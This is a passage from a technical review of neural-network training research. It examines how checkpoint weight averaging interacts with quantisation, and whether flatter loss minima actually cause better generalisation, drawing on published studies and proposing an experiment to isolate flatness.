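| Last checkpoint only | 0 | 1 |
| Equal (LAWA) | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| Linear, from 10/55 for the newest to 1/55 for the oldest | 3 | 0.127 |

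Linear shares remove a third of the lag but increase noise slightly. Wang and colleagues proved that, for a given lag, the least noisy average has shares that decrease linearly with age until they reach zero. Equal and linear shares both fit this pattern, and an EMA comes close.

The formula assumes that the checkpoints' deviations are independent, which requires widely spaced checkpoints. In a small image network, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.1 between deviations 500 steps apart. *A.X K2 Technical Report* averaged checkpoints 25 steps apart, although each step covered 64 million tokens. If deviations at that spacing were more strongly correlated, averaging would cancel less noise than the formula predicts.

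To bring in quantisation, Wang and colleagues use a simplified model of GPTQ. The expected error is the error before quantisation plus

c/(2ᵇ − 1)² · (‖μ‖² + V·noise),

where b is the number of bits, μ is the average of the mean weights, V is the total variance of one checkpoint and c is a constant. Noise matters here because it makes the weights longer on average, which spreads the levels further apart. The factor in front is 25 times larger at 2 bits than at 4. Cancelling noise should therefore be the priority at 2 bits, and reducing lag at 4 bits.

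They tested this on models with 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights, using ten checkpoints saved 500 steps apart and six sets of shares. Giving more influence to recent checkpoints improved predictions at 4 bits but worsened them at 2 bits. In the smallest model, for example, linear shares gave better predictions than equal shares at 4 bits but worse ones at 2 bits. The reversal appeared in all three models, with both GPTQ and another method, AWQ. Each trend rests on six closely related averages, but the reversal's consistency across models and methods makes chance a less likely explanation.

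The choice of shares may matter less in ordinary practice. The ten checkpoints spanned nearly 30% of each training run, so the oldest were far behind the newest. The LAWA window of Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues spanned about 1%, close to the best length in *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*

### Less noise or lower curvature

Averaging could help a quantised model by moving the weights closer to the bottom of the valley or to a flatter part of it. Suppose the weights sit a random displacement e from the bottom of a quadratic valley with Hessian H, and rounding adds an unrelated error q with mean zero. The expected loss above the bottom is the mean of ½eᵀHe plus the mean of ½qᵀHq. Averaging out noise in the weights reduces the first term, which lowers the loss by the same amount before and after quantisation. The second term is the loss that quantisation adds, and it shrinks only if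 the curvature or the rounding error does.

In the experiment with 160 million weights, the averaged model performed worse than the models trained with learning-rate decay before quantisation but matched or beat them afterwards, so quantisation must have damaged it less. If the loss is a fixed quadratic valley, less noise in the weights before quantisation can't explain this difference. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues attribute it to wider minima, but they report curvature only for runs with constant or falling learning rates, not for averaged weights. The Apertus test measured only loss.

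The theory of Wang and colleagues attributes the benefit to noise. It uses the same curvature for every average, and noise affects the damage only by making the rounding coarser. However, they also measured the Hessian trace for the 125-million-weight model:

| Training | Hessian trace | Perplexity before quantisation |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, last checkpoint | 1,605 | 35.58 |
| Constant rate, averaged | 1,385 | 31.79 |
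| Decay to zero | 1,859 | 31.38 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Averaging improved perplexity by almost the same amount as decay and also lowered the trace by 14%, whereas decay raised it by 16%. Averaging usually makes the weights smaller, which would tend to raise the trace, so weight size probably doesn't explain the drop.

This is direct evidence that averaging can lower curvature in a language model, though it comes from one small model. The averaged model's trace was 474 lower than the decayed model's. The unaveraged constant-rate checkpoint's trace was already 254 lower, so skipping the decay contributed slightly more to the difference than averaging did.

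## Whether flatness causes the gains

Networks trained with weight averaging, a different optimiser or SAM are sometimes both flatter and better. For flatness to be the reason, three conditions must hold:

1. The change in training makes the network flatter.
2. Making a network flatter improves its performance.
3. No other effect of the change explains the improvement.

The first condition can be checked by measurement, and it sometimes fails. On Code2, for example, SWA raised the score without lowering the top eigenvalue. The third condition is harder to establish because averaging also cancels noise and the separate mistakes of diverse networks, and a high learning rate has its own effects.

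The second condition follows almost directly from the Taylor expansion when quantisation or fine-tuning moves the weights. Whether it holds for new data is much less clear. Rescaling the weights changes the raw curvature without changing any predictions, so raw curvature alone can't affect accuracy. Scale-free measures avoid this problem, but they generally change only when the network's function changes too. So the claim to test is that, among functions that fit the training data equally well, flatter ones tend to do better on new data.

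### Correlations across thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, point out that a correlation between flatness and generalisation doesn't show that flatness improves generalisation. A higher learning rate might improve generalisation by making a network flatter, or it might have these two effects independently.

To reduce this problem, they varied seven settings, including learning rate, batch size, depth and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). Using three values for each setting, they trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, all to about the same training loss. They then tested how well some 40 measures predicted the gap between training and test accuracy.

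They scored each measure with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of networks ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly. They also averaged τ over small groups of networks that differed in only one setting. This average, Ψ, gives less credit to measures that only detect one influential setting. A measure that detected depth but was otherwise random would score 0.362 on τ but only 0.11 on Ψ.

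| Measure | τ | Ψ | Networks differing only in dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, scaled to each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.148 |
| Worst-case sharpness, unscaled | 0.400 | 0.398 | −0.359 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.119 |
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.762 |
| True gap plus a random error of about 2 points | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.657 |

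Scaled sharpness was among the best predictors and ranked about 74% of all pairs correctly. It also scored higher on Ψ than the true gap with a small random error added.

Scaled sharpness did less well in a stricter test by Jiang and colleagues. They calculated how much each measure helps to predict which of two networks has the smaller gap when up to two of the settings are already known. For the least favourable choice of settings, scaled sharpness removed only about 5% of the remaining uncertainty, though this was more than any other measure they tested.

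A measure that predicts well on average can also fail in particular settings. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) re-examines 24 measures derived from this study. Each always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one experimental setting. Some measures were fairly reliable in 90% of the settings on a dataset of house numbers, but none was reliable across both datasets.

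Jiang and colleagues also left out data augmentation, because networks trained with it often couldn't reach the required training loss. Later studies suggest this omission matters a lot.

### Weak and reversed correlations

Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the test on more modern networks. They used adaptive sharpness so that rescaling the weights within a network could not distort the results, but adaptive sharpness still depends on how confident the network is. For a classifier with one weight w and loss log(1 + e^(−w)), doubling w from 3 to 6 changes no predicted class but reduces w² times the curvature from 0.41 to 0.09. They therefore also measured sharpness after dividing each network's outputs by their standard deviation.

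They studied five groups of networks:

- 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet with different augmentation, weight decay and dropout
- 72 versions of CLIP, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings
- 50 copies of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with only the random seed varying
- 200 18-layer ResNets and 200 small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, keeping only those with at most 1% training error

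The table shows τ between worst-case adaptive sharpness and test error, so a positive number means flatter networks did better. The changed data were artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts, and corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

| Networks | Usual test data, outputs normalised | Usual test data, not normalised | Changed data, outputs normalised | Changed data, not normalised |
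|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet transformers | 0.08 | −0.42 | 0.09 | −0.27 |
| CLIP | 0.04 | 0.20 | −0.39 | −0.51 |
| BERT | 0.04 | 0.04 | −0.09 | −0.24 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNets | 0.30 | −0.36 | 0.18 | −0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 transformers | −0.20 | −0.68 | −0.23 | −0.63 |

Most of these correlations are weak or negative. The CLIP results on changed data are the hardest to reconcile with the flatness explanation, because sharper networks consistently extrapolated better. The learning rate is a likely reason. Higher rates during fine-tuning produced flatter networks but also did more damage to the features CLIP had learned from a much larger dataset. This is the common-cause problem that Jiang and colleagues described, except that here the learning rate makes flatness look harmful instead of helpful.

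The one clear exception was average-case sharpness with normalised outputs for the transformers trained from scratch, which had a τ of 0.46 on ImageNet and between 0.31 and 0.44 on five other test sets. That is close to the best result of Jiang and colleagues. But for the same measure, τ was −0.11 on ImageNet for transformers first trained on a larger version of the dataset, and −0.03 for CLIP.

The CIFAR-10 ResNets help reconcile the two studies. Sharpness was strongly correlated with test error among ResNets trained with the same augmentation and the same use of mixup, which blends pairs of training images, but the correlation did not hold across groups that differed in these settings. Jiang and colleagues used no augmentation, so they had no such groups to compare.

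### Flat solutions that fail

Correlations can't show whether flatness is ever enough to guarantee good performance. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied this with small networks whose flattest solutions they could work out exactly. They trained the networks on 100 examples, each a list of 30 numbers that were either +1 or −1. The correct output was the product of the first two numbers.

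If a network fits all n examples exactly under squared error, the trace of its Hessian is

(2/n) Σ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²,

where ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient of its output on example i with respect to the weights. In a two-layer rectifier network with a bias (an adjustable constant added to each neuron's input), each squared length is at least 2√31, or about 11.1. The trace therefore can't go below about 22.3.

Two very different networks reach this minimum, and their traces are identical. One has a separate neuron for each training example, which responds only to that example. It outputs zero for the roughly one billion other possible inputs, so it has learned nothing useful. The other has four neurons, one for each combination of the two relevant numbers, and is always right.

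Small changes to the architecture altered the result:

| Two-layer network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did SAM's solution generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | Yes | Yes |
| With bias | No | No |
| With simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| With simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

A neuron without a bias responds to about half of all inputs, so it can't easily single out one training example. When the neurons had biases, SAM found a flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay did, but its solution generalised much worse.

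The last row is a problem for condition 3 because SAM generalised almost perfectly even though there are equally flat solutions that only memorise the data. Something other than flatness must have led SAM to a solution that generalises, and Wen and colleagues don't know what. The networks are tiny, and the proof for batch normalisation needs a specially structured training set, so the results don't show how often this happens in practice.

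### Failures in convex problems

*Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2026) proves that flat minima can generalize poorly even when the loss is smooth and convex (a convex loss has no separate valleys). A simple version of the paper's construction has 1,024 weights and ten training examples. Each example switches every weight on or off at random, and its loss is half the sum of the squares of the weights that are on.

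The chance that all ten examples leave a given weight off is 1 in 1,024, so there is a 63% chance that at least one weight is never on during training. Moving such a weight from 0 to 1 doesn't change the training loss. But half of new examples switch it on, so the average loss on new data rises from 0 to 0.25.

The full construction adds one more weight and changes the loss so that it is exactly zero within a fixed distance of some minima. One of these perfectly flat minima does badly on new data, while a sharp minimum of the same problem does as well as possible.

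Schliserman and colleagues also proved that training can end at such points. Gradient descent on the worst nearby loss can reach a flat minimum that generalises badly. SAM, which approximates that procedure, can end at a sharp minimum even when a flat one exists, and can also generalise badly. Ordinary gradient descent and SGD do as well as possible in this setting when the learning rate is suitable. The bad results for both sharpness-aware methods still hold when the weights are averaged over any final stretch of the run.

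These are extreme worst cases. The number of weights in the construction grows exponentially with the number of examples, so 100 examples would require over 10³⁰ weights. The construction also has flat minima that generalise well. The proofs show that flatness alone does not guarantee good generalisation, but they are weak evidence about typical networks.

One practical concern about using SAM to test the effects of flatness is that its update doesn't necessarily lower the highest nearby loss, as Chen and Zhou (2026) point out in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. Their variant estimates the direction of the highest nearby loss more directly, and they report that it consistently generalises better than SAM. This result is expected if flatness helps, but the variant also changes the path of training, so the gain may have another cause.

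### Sharper networks that perform better

To control for chance differences between runs, Mason-Williams and colleagues gave the networks in each comparison the same starting weights and order of training data. The table shows averages over ten runs of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. For both scale-free measures, higher values mean sharper minima.

| Training | Test accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
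|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 58.6% | 0.032 | 35 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 66.3% | 0.107 | 75 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 68.8% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 71.4% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The best networks were by far the sharpest. They were also better calibrated (their confidence matched their accuracy more closely), and different runs made the same predictions more often.

Differences in how well the networks fit their training data probably explain part of this. The accuracies and generalisation gaps imply that the baseline reached 100% accuracy on the training images, while the network trained with both augmentation and SAM reached about 97.7%. Greater confidence lowers measured sharpness, so the baseline may look flat because it fits the training images so completely.

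Comparing the baseline with SAM alone is fairer, since both networks reached about 100% training accuracy. SAM's network was still two to three times sharper. SAM therefore failed condition 1, which it was designed to satisfy, although the two networks could differ in confidence.

Sharper networks were not reliably more accurate either. With SAM's neighbourhood size ρ at 0.25, accuracy was 83.5% and relative flatness was 4,876. With ρ at 0.5, relative flatness was similar, at 4,156, but accuracy fell to 62.9%. A ρ of 0.0025 gave a network that was flatter and slightly more accurate than the baseline.

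In a simpler experiment, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained networks to separate two rings of points, then moved the rings closer together. Every network classified the test points perfectly, but the minima became sharper as the gap narrowed. This suggests that a good network might need to be sharp when its task requires a precise boundary. The result is a bigger problem for comparing sharpness across tasks than for comparing two networks trained for the same task.

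### How far better measures and comparisons help

One objection is that many of these tests use the wrong measure or compare the wrong networks. Correcting for the scale of the weights raised τ from 0.400 to 0.484 in the study by Jiang and colleagues. But among the CIFAR-10 ResNets that Andriushchenko and colleagues studied, the best adaptive measure did no better than the best unscaled one, with both reaching 0.30.

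Andriushchenko and colleagues used a simple regression model to show that no single measure of sharpness can suit every dataset. If each coefficient is the product of two weights, a suitably scaled average-case sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, while the worst-case version equals the largest absolute value. A solution with coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) has a sum of 1 and a maximum of 1. A solution with coefficients (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has a sum of 2 and a maximum of 0.5, so the two measures rank the solutions in opposite orders.

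The average-case measure predicts test loss better when most of the true coefficients are zero. Across 200 such models, its correlation with test loss (τ) was about 0.8. The worst-case measure suits problems in which many coefficients are of similar size. Choosing between them requires knowing something about the true coefficients in advance, which is rarely possible for photographs or text.

Flatness also correlates more strongly with accuracy when the networks compared share an optimiser and architecture, as with Muon at a fixed learning rate and the ResNets grouped by augmentation. But the learning rate still varied within the ResNet groups and correlated closely with sharpness, so flatness may have predicted accuracy there only because it was a proxy for the learning rate.

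The BERT networks avoid this problem because they differed only in their random seeds. Their error on one set of changed data ranged from 45% to 95%, which is enough variation to test whether flatness explains it. Worst-case sharpness was nearly unrelated to error, and one average-case version had a τ of −0.58, meaning that sharper networks tended to do better. This is only one fine-tuning task, but it is a fair test of the reply, and flatness did not predict lower error.

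A correlation between flatness and performance among networks trained without weight averaging doesn't show that averaging works by making networks flatter, because averaging changes the training method.

The claim that flatness causes the gains is easier to defend when flatness is measured against the specific change the network faces. Curvature along the fine-tuning direction is directly relevant to forgetting, and flatness of the adversarial loss was a much better guide to robustness than flatness of the ordinary loss. For new data, the equivalent measure would be curvature along the shift from the training minimum to the test minimum, but that shift is unknown during training.

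Changing flatness directly gives better evidence of causation than any correlation. Han and colleagues did this in a 2025 study of grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and only much later generalises. According to Mason-Williams and colleagues, preventing the network from becoming flatter, on one scale-free measure, hindered generalisation. This is some of the best evidence for condition 2, although the intervention could have disrupted training in other ways.

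### An experiment to isolate flatness

A similar intervention could separate the effect of flatness from those of averaging and the learning rate. Researchers would branch several runs from one partly trained network, with the same order of training data. Each run would add a penalty that holds a scale-free measure of curvature at one of perhaps five levels. Half the runs would keep the learning rate constant and half would lower it to zero. Every curvature level would have to be low enough for training to be stable at the constant rate.

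Each run would provide two networks, the last checkpoint and an average of recent checkpoints. Because averaging can change curvature, the researchers would measure every network's flatness after averaging and compare networks that are equally flat. They would also need to match training loss. This is easier with the runs that lower the learning rate, which removes noise without averaging.

The possible explanations predict different results:

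- **Flatness:** performance improves steadily as curvature falls, whatever the learning rate and with or without averaging. Averaged and single networks with the same curvature and training loss do equally well.
- **Noise reduction:** at the same curvature, averaged networks beat single checkpoints from constant-rate runs but not those from runs with a falling rate. For a given spread of checkpoints, the gain is largest where curvature is highest.
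- **Learning rate:** networks trained at a constant rate stay ahead of the others even after matching for curvature, noise and training loss.

The penalty could also affect performance in ways unrelated to flatness. To check for this, researchers could use two different penalties to reach the same curvature. If flatness causes the gains, both should give the same performance. They could also test a third penalty that disturbs training about as much as the other two but leaves curvature unchanged.

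With ten starting points, the main design needs 100 short runs, far fewer than the 10,000 networks that Jiang and colleagues trained. The researchers would test every network on new data from the same source, on data from changed conditions, under adversarial attack, and after adding noise proportional to the size of the weights. Flatter networks should lose less performance in the noise test almost by definition, so if they didn't, the penalty would have failed to control the curvature that matters.
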